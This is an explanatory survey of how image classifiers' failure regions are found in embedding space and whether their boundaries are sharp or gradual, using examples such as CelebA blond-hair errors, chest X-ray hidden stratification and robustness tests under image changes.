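# Fuzzy boundaries of failure regions in image embedding space

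## How failure regions are found in image embeddings

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, and its mistakes tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of picture. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which gives the picture's position in a space where similar pictures lie close together. The classifier's mistakes therefore tend to cluster in certain parts of that space. A failure region is a part where the classifier's error rate is at or above a chosen cutoff. Most methods for finding these regions give them a definite edge, so that every image is either inside or outside.

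A much-studied case is a classifier that looks at a face and decides whether the person has blond hair. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained one on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do very well in training by treating signs of gender as signs of hair colour.

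The average hides this because blond men are rare in the test set as well. *ExMap* (2024) lists 180 of them among 19,962 test images, so 41.1% means 74 right and 106 wrong. Those 106 errors come to about half a percentage point of the whole test set. A classifier that got every blond man right, and was otherwise no better, would score about 95.3% instead of 94.8%, and few people would look twice at the difference. (Some of the 106 may not even be the classifier's fault: according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), CelebA's labels are partly inconsistent.)

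The same pattern can be dangerous in medicine. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, so the classifier did worst on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The overall figure stayed high because four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

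Newer models have the problem too. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found that two models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, though one of them detected 64% of the cases of another lung finding. The models' overall accuracies were 53.4% and 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy was therefore enough to reveal a problem here, but not to identify which diagnosis the models always missed.

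### What distance means in an embedding

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last hidden layer produces the final list before the output. In ResNet-18, a small and common image network, this list has 512 numbers. The output layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

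The loss measures how bad the classifier's prediction was on an image whose true class is known. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.3. Loss comes in degrees, so two images that both count as misclassified can have very different losses.

The last hidden layer is the easiest embedding to obtain, since the classifier already computes it. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) bases its search method on the observation that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in this layer. Part of the logic is that the classifier's scores are weighted sums of the layer's values, so two images with nearly the same embedding must get nearly the same scores. Distance in this space is meant to reflect similarity for the classifier's task.

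Those purposes may be too narrow. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variation, which is often what an auditor is looking for. A badly exposed X-ray might land among well-exposed hard cases, so that badly exposed images would not form a cluster. Blond men should be easier to find, because the classifier relies on gender and its hidden layer should carry traces of it. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) shows an embedding in which blond men stand out clearly, along with a second weak spot, blond women playing sports. GEORGE, an earlier clustering method, had needed another model's embedding to find the blond men.

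The main alternative is to embed the images with a separate model, most often CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network embeds the images and another embeds the texts, both into the same space. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones, about a billion per step with batches of 32,768 pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. A photograph ends up close to captions that fit it, and distance is meant to reflect similarity in meaning.

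Researchers disagree about whether the distance between two images in CLIP's embedding space reflects how similar they are. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so two images equally close to a caption could lie near each other or far apart. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that many captions together remove this freedom. If the embedding has d dimensions, an image's similarities to d independent captions determine its position, and these positions determine the distances between images. They also tested image search on an easy set of cat and dog photographs, where CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100 and DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, scored 81.8. A cat can still lie closer to a dog than to another cat, which they consider normal because photographs can be alike in many ways other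 than the animal they show.

Their algebra shows that the distances are not arbitrary, but not that they track the trait that causes a particular classifier's errors. The best evidence on that point comes from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which compared embeddings in tests where the images a method should find were known in advance. On natural images, the share of the top ten images that belonged to the right group was nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP than with the trained classifier's own hidden layer. The gap was much smaller where the classifier had learned a false association like the one between hair and gender. In the same tests, a network trained without any text did as well as CLIP, so the gain may come less from language than from using a second model.

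### The slice discovery problem

An error slice is a group of images that share a recognisable feature and on which the classifier does markedly worse than overall. If the data include a label for the feature, the slice can be found by counting the errors among images with that label. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that looks for error slices nobody has annotated. It is based on the assumption that a slice, which people define by what the images show, also occupies a compact region of the embedding space.

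Eyuboglu and colleagues stated the problem formally, and later versions stay close to theirs. The inputs are a trained classifier and a set of labelled images. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an image and its label and returns 1 if the image belongs to a particular group and 0 if it does not. The images have to be ones the classifier did not train on, because networks fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. The hair-colour classifier, for example, got 99.9% of even its worst group right in training, which left almost no errors to group.

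A group of images, or slice, must have high error and be coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues require accuracy to be lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a margin ε, which they set at 10 percentage points for their trained models. Yu and colleagues instead compare the slice's average loss with that of the whole population. When the slice is small, comparing it with the whole population rather than with the images outside it makes little difference. Coherence is the degree to which the images share a feature that a person can recognise and name, and there is no agreed formula for it.

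A high error rate and a shared pattern are each easy to achieve alone, but the two goals can conflict. Collecting every misclassified image gives an error rate of 100% but usually no pattern. When d'Eon and colleagues took the highest-loss images from a classifier that predicts gender from faces, they got a mix of covered, blurred, badly lit and half-cropped faces. Their search for compact high-loss regions found faces in profile, and then young children. For blond hair, Yu and colleagues likewise saw no common trait when they sorted images by loss. Their own method returned a slice whose sampled images were all men, with 33.8% accuracy against 76.4% for blond people in general. Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, found a slice with even lower accuracy, 26.3%, but it was less coherent by Yu and colleagues' measure.

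The formal test of success is also lenient. A method succeeds on a true slice if more than a fraction β of the images it returns belong to that slice, no matter how much of the slice it misses. A function that returned 20 of the 180 images of blond men and no other images would get a perfect score without having found the slice's boundary.

### From images to named groups

Most methods embed the images, group them, rank the groups by error and describe the worst ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) followed these steps at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that wants to test military vehicle recognition. They first tried the procedure on 887 photographs of dogs, using a breed classifier that got 90% of them right. They embedded the same photographs with a version of CLIP and subtracted the breed's average from each embedding, so that the remainder would mostly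 reflect the dog's surroundings.

Methods for grouping images use two basic ideas, nearest neighbours and clustering. An image's nearest neighbours are the k images closest to it. Yu and colleagues link every image to its neighbours to form a graph, then measure a group's coherence by how densely its members are linked to one another. Clustering divides the images into groups whose members lie close together. The simplest algorithm, k-means, places k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Alblas and colleagues used an algorithm that can leave images out. It left out 469 of the 887 images and grouped the rest into nine clusters.

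The clusters can then be ranked by the classifier's accuracy on each. It correctly classified 96% of the dogs on grass, 94% of the dogs in snow, and 71% of the images in the worst cluster. To describe the clusters, Alblas and colleagues gave a generative model a collage of ten images from each and asked for five descriptive terms. The terms for the worst cluster included cluttered backgrounds, low resolution or blur, and varied lighting.

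That is a plausible weakness, but the evidence for it is thin. The cluster has 14 images, so 71% accuracy means the classifier got four wrong, where its overall accuracy would predict one or two. Even in this worst cluster, it got most images right. The evidence is stronger for vehicles cut from three videos of Ukraine, where the worst cluster had 44% accuracy over 57 images. But that cluster matched one of the videos almost exactly, so the researchers could have learned as much from the existing metadata.

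Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier run k-means on the hidden layer of their X-ray classifier. Among patients with a collapsed lung, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The high-error cluster was therefore mostly untreated patients, but it included some treated ones, and some untreated patients fell in the low-error cluster. The same procedure produced almost no separation on a set of bone X-rays.

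Some methods combine grouping and ranking. Spotlight searches directly for a region of high loss, and Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, takes labels and predictions into account when forming groups. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups only misclassified images, so every group has an error rate of 100%, and readers can't tell from a group how often the classifier succeeds on similar images.

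All these methods group images first and name the groups afterwards, which *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls slice-then-tag. The paper argues that embeddings such as CLIP's entangle many traits, so the groups often lack a clear theme and the names can be nonsense. Its own method, tag-then-slice, uses a multimodal model to list attributes that might matter, such as pose, background and lighting, and to tag every image. *HiBug2* then measures accuracy for combinations of tags. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, so it drops any with fewer than ten images. *PRIME* (2023) also tags first, and keeps a tag in a description only if removing it would leave an easier group of images.

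When a method groups images by tag, the tags show what the images in each group have in common. However, the method can't find a failure whose cause is missing from its list of tags. Clustering doesn't need such a list, but someone has to work out what the images in each cluster have in common.

### Where the edge falls and who pays for it

Under the standard definition, an image is either in a slice or not. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) allows an image to belong to several slices at once, but membership in each is still yes or no. Tagging has the same effect, even for a trait like blondness that comes in degrees. The evaluation procedure in *Domino* is less strict than the definition and accepts scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no membership assumes that a classifier's errors stop at a sharp boundary. This assumption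 needs examining because people act on where the boundary falls.

Failure regions are mostly useful to people who decide whether to deploy a classifier and people who have to repair it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients and so should probably not be used in a children's hospital. Auditors also use failure regions to trace the causes of errors. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) linked much of a performance gap between male and female patients in collapsed-lung detection to chest drains. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

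A misplaced boundary can lead people repairing a model to collect the wrong data. HiBug2 ranks slices by performance and retrieves matching images from a pool, starting with the worst slice. Women make up 2,480 of the 2,660 blond faces in the CelebA test set. If the group around the blond men were widened to include all blond people, most of the new images would therefore show women, and the shortage of blond men would remain.

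Drawing a failure region's boundary too wide also produces false warnings. A warning to distrust the breed classifier on every image in that worst dog cluster would have been wrong for ten of its fourteen images.

If the boundary of a failure region is drawn too narrowly, a patient whose X-ray falls just outside it gets no extra check, even if the classifier is nearly as unreliable there as it is inside. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry about a model that wins clinical or regulatory approval on its overall results while it misses the untreated patients. Slice discovery should guard against that, but Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it can also give practitioners a false sense of security about failures it did not recover.

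## What a fuzzy boundary is

A failure region has a fuzzy boundary when the classifier's error rate changes gradually across the region's edge, so correctly classified and misclassified images lie side by side there. Making this precise requires defining the error rate at a single point in the embedding and then choosing a cutoff.

### The error rate at a place

Let φ(x) be the embedding of an image x, f(x) the class that the classifier predicts, and y the true class. The local error rate at a position z is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an image drawn from that position:

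r(z) = P( f(x) ≠ y, given that φ(x) = z )

If 100 images landed exactly at z and the classifier got 30 of them wrong, the natural estimate of r(z) would be 0.3. Two photographs almost never land at exactly the same position, so people estimate r(z) from nearby images.

The error rate at a position also depends on which images the classifier is used on. For example, two hospitals using the same X-ray classifier could have different error rates at the same position if one treats more patients with chest drains and the embedding does not record whether a drain is present.

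The failure region for a cutoff t is the set of positions z where r(z) is at least t, like the land above a contour line on a map. For any given t, the edge of the region is exact. The 200-metre and 210-metre contours are also exact lines, but they are far apart on a gentle slope and nearly touch on a cliff. The width of a boundary is the distance that the edge moves when t changes.

### How wide a boundary is

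One dimension is enough for an example. Suppose that images lie along a line and that the local error rate is

r(z) = 0.05 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(z − 5)/w))

Far to the left the classifier gets 5% of images wrong, far to the right it gets 80% wrong, and at z = 5 the rate is halfway between, at 42.5%. The number w sets how gradual the climb is. Setting r(z) equal to t and solving for z gives the position of the edge:

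z = 5 − w × ln(0.75/(t − 0.05) − 1)

With w = 1, raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the edge from 3.61 to 6.01, so the boundary is 2.40 wide. With w = 0.1, the same change moves the edge only from 4.86 to 5.10, a width of 0.24. If the images were spread evenly between 0 and 10, raising the cutoff would remove 24% of them from the failure region in the gradual case (w = 1) and 2.4% in the steep case (w = 0.1).

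A boundary's width depends on the two cutoffs used to define it. For example, the gradual curve has a width of 4.51 between cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.7. When the cutoff t changes by a very small amount, the edge moves by that amount divided by the slope of r(z), so the boundary is widest where the curve is flattest. The same rule holds in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, where the slope is measured in the steepest direction.

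Width also depends on the embedding's scale, since multiplying every embedding by ten makes every boundary ten times as wide. It therefore needs to be compared with another distance in the same space, such as the usual distance between images. *PRIME* measured an average distance of 9.49 between two random CelebA photographs in one version of CLIP, so a boundary 2.40 wide would span about a quarter of that distance.

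Slice discovery methods usually judge a group by its average error, which can put the edge in a different place than a threshold on local error would. On the gradual curve, with images spread evenly from 0 to 10, the local error rate reaches 0.6 at 6.01. But the longest stretch ending at 10 with an *average* error rate of 0.6 starts at about 3.4, where the classifier gets only 18% of images wrong. The high error rates near 10 offset the low ones near the edge.

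### Three things that people call fuzzy

The edge of a failure region can seem fuzzy because the error rate changes gradually, because nobody has tested enough images to locate the edge, or because the word that describes the region is vague. These problems need different remedies, and each can occur without the others.

A gradual change in error rate can make a boundary fuzzy by itself. Suppose a computer darkens photographs in exact steps, and a classifier is tested on a million photographs at each step. Its error rate rises from 5% to 80% over a dozen steps. With a million photographs, an estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, so there is practically no doubt about where the error rate crosses a chosen cutoff. The description "six steps darker than the original" is also precise. The boundary is still a dozen steps wide, and testing another million photographs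 would not narrow it.

Now imagine a program with a bug that blanks out every image more than 1,024 pixels wide before the classifier sees it. The classifier fails on all of those images and, let us say, on no others. An auditor who has tried only images 900 and 1,200 pixels wide knows that the edge lies somewhere between the two, but not where. The error rate jumps from 0 to 1 at a single width, and a width in pixels is a precise description. Only the auditor's knowledge is blurred, and a few more tests would fix that. (Confidence intervals measure this kind of doubt.)

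Finally, suppose engineers know that a classifier fails on every image with an average brightness below 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and succeeds on all the rest. They write in the manual that it "fails on dark images". The boundary is sharp and known, but the word "dark" has no cutoff at 40, so two readers of the manual will sort the same photographs differently.

How often people disagree about whether an image fits a label depends on the label. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently mark 40 traits on the same 1,000 faces. The two disagreed about eyeglasses on only three faces, each with glasses pushed up onto the head. They disagreed about "blurry" on 118 faces, "young" on 169 and "high cheekbones" on 512, where their agreement was no better than chance.

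For blond hair, the trait in this field's most common example, they disagreed on 101 faces. Only about one CelebA face in seven carries the blond label, so a random thousand faces would contain around 140 blond ones, and 101 disagreements is a large number by comparison. A careful definition can reduce such disagreements but not end them. Wu and colleagues defined "mouth slightly open" to include mouths with a straw or cigarette between the lips, but they still found photographs where they could not tell whether the lips touched.

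### Degree of membership and chance of error

Fuzzy-set theory deals with vague words of this kind. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1964) proposed giving each object a grade from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to a class. One of its examples is the class of numbers much greater than 1, in which 10 has a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95. These grades measure degree of membership, whereas a local error rate measures frequency, so a rate of 0.2 means that the classifier gets a fifth of the images drawn from that position wrong.

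Grades and probabilities also combine differently. In Zadeh's scheme, an image that is dark to degree 0.6 and small to degree 0.7 is "dark and small" to degree 0.6, the lower of the two grades. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) point out in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that no such rule exists for probabilities. If one classifier gets 60% of the images at a position wrong and another gets 70% wrong, the share that both get wrong could be anything from 30% to 60%.

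For embeddings, a membership grade differs from a local error rate in an important way when many images share a position. When objects with different grades land on the same point, Zadeh gives the point the largest of their grades. If every misclassified image has a grade of 1 and every other image has a grade of 0, a point with one error among a hundred images gets a grade of 1, although its local error rate is 0.01.

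The membership weights that some slice discovery methods assign to images measure how well an image fits a group, not the classifier's error rate. An image with a weight of 0.9 fits its group well, but if the classifier is wrong on 30% of that group, it probably still classifies the image correctly.

### How sharp errors can have a gradual edge

A trained classifier gives the same answer every time for the same photograph, and each photograph in a test set has one label. The classifier is therefore either right or wrong about each photograph, so the set of misclassified photographs is sharply defined. This seems to imply that the region containing them has a sharp edge too.

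Most of this argument is sound. Ordinary image classifiers give repeatable answers once trained, so the gradual edge does not come from randomness in the classifier. Each photograph also has one label, although the labels are less reliable than they look. Wu and colleagues collected 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and in 112 of those pairs only one copy was labeled "blond". A classifier that gives both copies the same answer must be wrong about one of them. Still, each copy has a single label, so the misclassified images form a sharp set.

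A failure region consists of positions in an embedding space, and many different images can share one position. A common version of CLIP reduces a photograph to 512 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528, so most of the detail is lost. Two photographs can have nearly the same embedding but differ in the light on the hair or the angle of the head, and the classifier may respond to those details. If it gets 70 out of 100 such photographs wrong, the local error rate is 0.7, even though each individual result is definitely right or wrong.

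The edge is gradual if the mixture changes slowly with position. Near the middle of a region, most of the images may have the detail that misleads the classifier. Further out, perhaps half of them do, and further still, hardly any do.

### Would a perfect embedding have sharp edges?

If the mixing occurs because the embedding lacks certain details, an embedding that kept those details should remove it. The fuzziness would then be a fault of the embedding, and we could learn nothing about the classifier from it.

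In principle, measuring more features can make a fuzzy boundary sharp. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap when an observer measures a single feature of each object, so nobody can tell which class an object in the overlap belongs to. Once the observer measures a second feature, the two classes separate completely. The same could happen at the edge of a failure region, where the two classes are correctly classified and misclassified images.

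For images of a single class, the failure region has a sharp boundary in the classifier's own last hidden layer. All images at the same position in that layer get the same prediction, so among photographs of blond people, for example, the local error rate at any position is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The edge of the failure region is the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches.

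This sharp region is of little use. It contains every blond person whom the classifier labels not blond, so it only repeats the list of errors without identifying a feature they share. Applying it to a new photograph also requires already knowing whether the person is blond, which is what the classifier was meant to determine. When blond and dark-haired people are considered together, correct and incorrect answers mix again. Both kinds of people can share a position near the decision boundary, where the classifier gives them all the same answer and is wrong about some of them.

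Keeping every pixel would also make the edges sharp, because each distinct image would have its own position. But a new photograph would land where no tested image had been, so an auditor would have to estimate its chance of failure by averaging over its neighbours, which would make the edges gradual again.

Adding a few more features causes a milder form of the same problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes that extra dimensions make a model harder to fit, so it needs more data. If the number of test images is fixed, an embedding with more features may therefore replace a gradual boundary with one whose position is uncertain.

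*JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra features reduce this kind of uncertainty on average but can increase it for particular groups. In its example, a property seems almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which raises the chance of a sale towards one half.

Blond hair in CelebA works the same way. The classifier that Yu and colleagues trained got 24% of blond people wrong, but 62% of blond men, its worst group. Learning that a blond person is a man therefore makes the outcome less certain. A standard measure of how mixed a group is multiplies the error rate by the accuracy, which gives 0 when all the outcomes agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The result is 0.180 for all blond people, 0.235 for the men and 0.165 for the women. The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.170. Gender is the best-known cause of this classifier's errors, but an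 embedding that recorded it perfectly would remove only about a twentieth of the mixing.

In a perfect embedding, failure regions would therefore have sharp edges, but that sharpness would mostly not help predict errors on new images. In the embeddings people actually use, the edges are probably somewhat gradual.

### How mixed the reported slices are

Published slices usually contain many images that the classifier gets right. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) grouped test images by which training images had affected the classifier's predictions on them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reported 25 slices with 954 images in total. The classifier got about 333 of them right.

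| Group of images | Accuracy in the group | Accuracy for comparison | How the group was selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people in CelebA (Yu and colleagues) | 33.8% | 76.4%, all blond people | 5% of the images; settings chosen for coherence, with accuracy well below the overall figure |
| 25 slices of ImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | 34.9% | 69%, all images | At most 40% accuracy and at least 25 images per slice |
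| Black apes hanging from branches (*PRIME*) | 41.88% | 86.23%, all apes | Three shared tags, a large drop in accuracy and a minimum number of images |
| Military vehicles in Ukraine (Alblas and colleagues) | 44% | About 78%, all vehicles | Clustered without regard to errors; the worst of six clusters |

These percentages depend heavily on the selection rules. Slices chosen for having at most 40% accuracy cannot average more than 40%, whatever the classifier. Only the military vehicles row uses groups formed without looking at errors, and even its 44% is the worst of several results.

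Selection can also make a group look worse than it is. If the classifier's true accuracy on some kind of image is 50%, it will still get ten or fewer right in about one in five samples of 25, and those samples will meet the 40% rule by chance. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same images they used to pick the slices, so their 34.9% is probably somewhat too low. The figure for apes is more reliable because *PRIME* checked the same three tags on new images and got 41.18%. Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy on different images from the ones they used to find their slice.

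None of the four rows shows that a boundary is gradual. A region can contain both correctly and incorrectly classified images throughout and still have a sharp edge, as in the example with w = 0.1, where the classifier gets one image in five right even deep inside the region. To tell whether the edge is sharp or gradual, one has to know how accuracy changes from inside the region to outside it.

Yu and colleagues come close to measuring this by repeating their search for blond people with slices of different sizes. Accuracy was 33.8% when the slice held 5% of the images, 48.9% at 10%, 56.6% at 20% and 67.7% at 30%. Some of that rise would occur even if the failure region had a sharp edge, since a slice larger than the region includes easy images from outside it. Subtracting each slice from the next larger one removes this effect. The classifier got 34% of the first 133 images right, 64% of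 the next 133, 64% of the 266 after those and 90% of the last 266.

That looks like a gradual boundary, with a broad middle zone where the classifier gets about a third of the images wrong. But the subtraction is valid only if each slice contains all the smaller ones, which may not be true because the method ran a new search for each size. A search that put the images in a slightly wrong order would also make a sharp edge look gradual.

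### Ten images on a line

A much smaller example makes it easier to compare ways of drawing the boundary. Ten images lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line, and the classifier gets five of them wrong:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The errors are more common on the right, but no single stretch of the line contains all of them without also including correct images. A region that starts at position 4 contains all five errors, along with two correct images at 5 and 9. Starting the region at position 6 reduces the correct images to one but misses the error at 4.

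Ten images are also too few to show whether the error rate rises gradually or suddenly. The probability of getting exactly these ten results is about 0.0059 under the gradual curve from earlier (w = 1) and about 0.0020 under the steep curve (w = 0.1). The results therefore favour the gradual curve by about three to one, which is weak evidence. Without the error at position 4, the other nine results would favour the steep curve by 1.7 to one.

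## Why errors set in gradually as images change

As a photograph gets darker, a classifier that labeled it correctly starts to get it wrong at a particular level of darkness. That level differs between photographs, so the error rate over a whole collection rises gradually. Uncertain labels and random variation in training can make the rise even more gradual.

### Margins

An image's margin is the classifier's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If a photograph of a blond person scores 7 for "blond" and 4 for "not blond", its margin is 3. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. An image with a margin of 0 lies on the decision boundary.

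Suppose a computer darkens photographs in equal steps, and each step lowers every margin by 0.5. A photograph that starts with a margin of 3 reaches the decision boundary at step 6, and one that starts with 5 reaches it at step 10. If the starting margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the error rate after d steps is the share of photographs that started below 0.5d:

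error rate = Φ((0.5d − 4) / 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Steps of darkening | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

In this example, each photograph goes from correct to misclassified abruptly, but different photographs do so at different steps. The width of the boundary is the standard deviation of the starting margins divided by the speed at which they fall, which is 2/0.5, or 4 steps. Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the edge by 4.4 steps. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 2, the same change would move the edge by less than half a step. A classifier that inspects one product on a factory line could therefore have a much sharper edge than one that handles holiday snapshots.

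The margin may also fall faster for some photographs than for others. If the drop per step has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs, the error rate at step 12 is 74% instead of 84%, because errors on some photographs begin much later.

Real margins may also shrink unevenly, so that one image flips from right to wrong and back again as it changes. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, mirrored images and shifted them slightly. The classifier's outputs tended to change more for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that embeddings can be unstable too. Shifting images by a single pixel, to imitate a tiny turn of the camera, significantly changed the representation of about 40% of the test images in models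 such as DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video provides slightly different images without editing. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues picked a random frame from each video and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Frames this close in time can still look different if the camera or the object moves, so four trained annotators compared 71,660 pairs of frames.

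The annotators rejected pairs with significant motion, a marked change in background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that appeared in only one frame. They then reviewed every doubtful pair together and kept a frame only if a strict majority found it similar. They kept about 81% of the pairs, from 3,139 videos in two collections.

In the first collection, the best classifier got 84.8% of single frames right, but 70.2% when it also had to get every similar frame right. In the second collection, the figures were 92.9% and 84.7%.

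The stricter test can produce a large drop even when errors are rare. A classifier that got 1% of frames wrong at random would fail on 18% of 20-frame sequences. In the first collection, the classifier was wrong on 15.2% of frames. If those errors had fallen at random, it would have got 20 frames in a row right in about 4% of the videos, but it did so in about 70%. Most errors must therefore come in runs, as one would expect if similar frames sit together inside or outside a failure region. But in at least 14.6% of the videos, the classifier was right on the chosen frame and wrong on a near-identical neighbour, so those videos straddle the edge of a failure region.

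Models newer than those classifiers still change their answers on near-identical pictures. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested vision–language models, which answer questions about a picture in text. They made the pictures in physics questions about half a photographic stop brighter or darker, and counted a question as flipped if any of 15 random changes altered the answer. GPT-5.5 flipped on 9.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, although both answered more than 90% correctly with the original pictures. Two smaller open models flipped on 47.6% and 62.4%.

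Different models tended to change their answers on the same questions. One of the small models changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did, so much of the instability seems to come from the images and questions. The same small model also changed its answer at least once on 57% of 192 questions when Jung and colleagues repeatedly rotated medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees.

These results only partly fit the margin model. The models reason in writing before they answer, and their confidence on the original picture hardly predicted whether their answers would flip. The uncertainty appeared later, at the words where the two lines of reasoning diverged. At 93% of those points, the two most likely next words had probabilities less than 0.3 apart, compared with 12% elsewhere. A reasoning model may cross many small decision boundaries before reaching one answer, whereas an ordinary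 classifier compares its scores once.

### Changing images by degrees

Experimenters can also change images gradually in ways they choose. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from text, to make images of 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, they trained small sets of extra weights that each add snow, fog, a cartoon style or one of 11 other changes. Multiplying the snow weights by a larger number adds more snow but leaves the object and layout roughly unchanged. They tested more than 40 classifiers at five strengths of each change.

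The failure point recorded for each image was the lowest strength of the image change at which the classifier got it wrong. The margin first drops below zero at this point, so a histogram of failure points directly shows how gradual the boundary is. Failures built up gradually under snow, while most failure points under the cartoon style fell around a strength of 1.5.

Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have started to label images "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes. This would produce a sharp edge because a rival class whose score jumps for every image at once lowers all the margins together. How sharply failures rise also depends on the classifier. As images came to look more like paintings, failures built up gradually in the network DeiT3 but rose sharply at 1.5 in ConvNeXt.

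In a test on ten kinds of object, accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0. This delay would be expected if most images start well away from a failure region. However, five strengths are too few to show how abruptly errors increase, because a gradual rise between two tested strengths would look like a jump. Heavy snow can also bury the object, so the classifier's "error" may be reasonable. The researchers filtered out such images automatically, and people who checked a sample found that about 1% remained.

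How abruptly accuracy falls under one kind of image change may not predict how abruptly it falls under another. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) scored how abruptly accuracy collapsed in 285 pairings of a visual system, biological or artificial, with an experiment. One property of the systems was associated with a more abrupt collapse in experiments that added noise, but with a smoother decline in experiments that manipulated the signal.

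A model's answers can also change gradually where the truth changes abruptly. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated scenes such as a box near the edge of a desk, where a tiny shift decides whether the box falls. They moved 16 scenes through 30 positions each and had a vision–language model predict the outcome from a still picture. The true outcome jumps at a single position, but the model's answers followed a roughly S-shaped curve.

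With such a curve, errors occur on both sides of the tipping point. The model is nearly guessing close to that point and improves in either direction, so the failure region is a strip around it with two gradual edges. A program that measured the same pictures came close to the true tipping point, so the pictures did not cause the errors.

### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative network turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, which is the reverse of computing an embedding. Experimenters can therefore choose a position in the latent space and make as many images there as they like.

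Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, studied a classifier's failures on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They generated digits of known class and ran the classifier on them. For each coordinate of the latent code, they computed how strongly a small change would lower the true class's score, then averaged the result over many images. They used these averages to rank the coordinates by how much they mattered to the classifier. They then found the centre of the correctly classified codes and measured how accuracy changed with distance from it.

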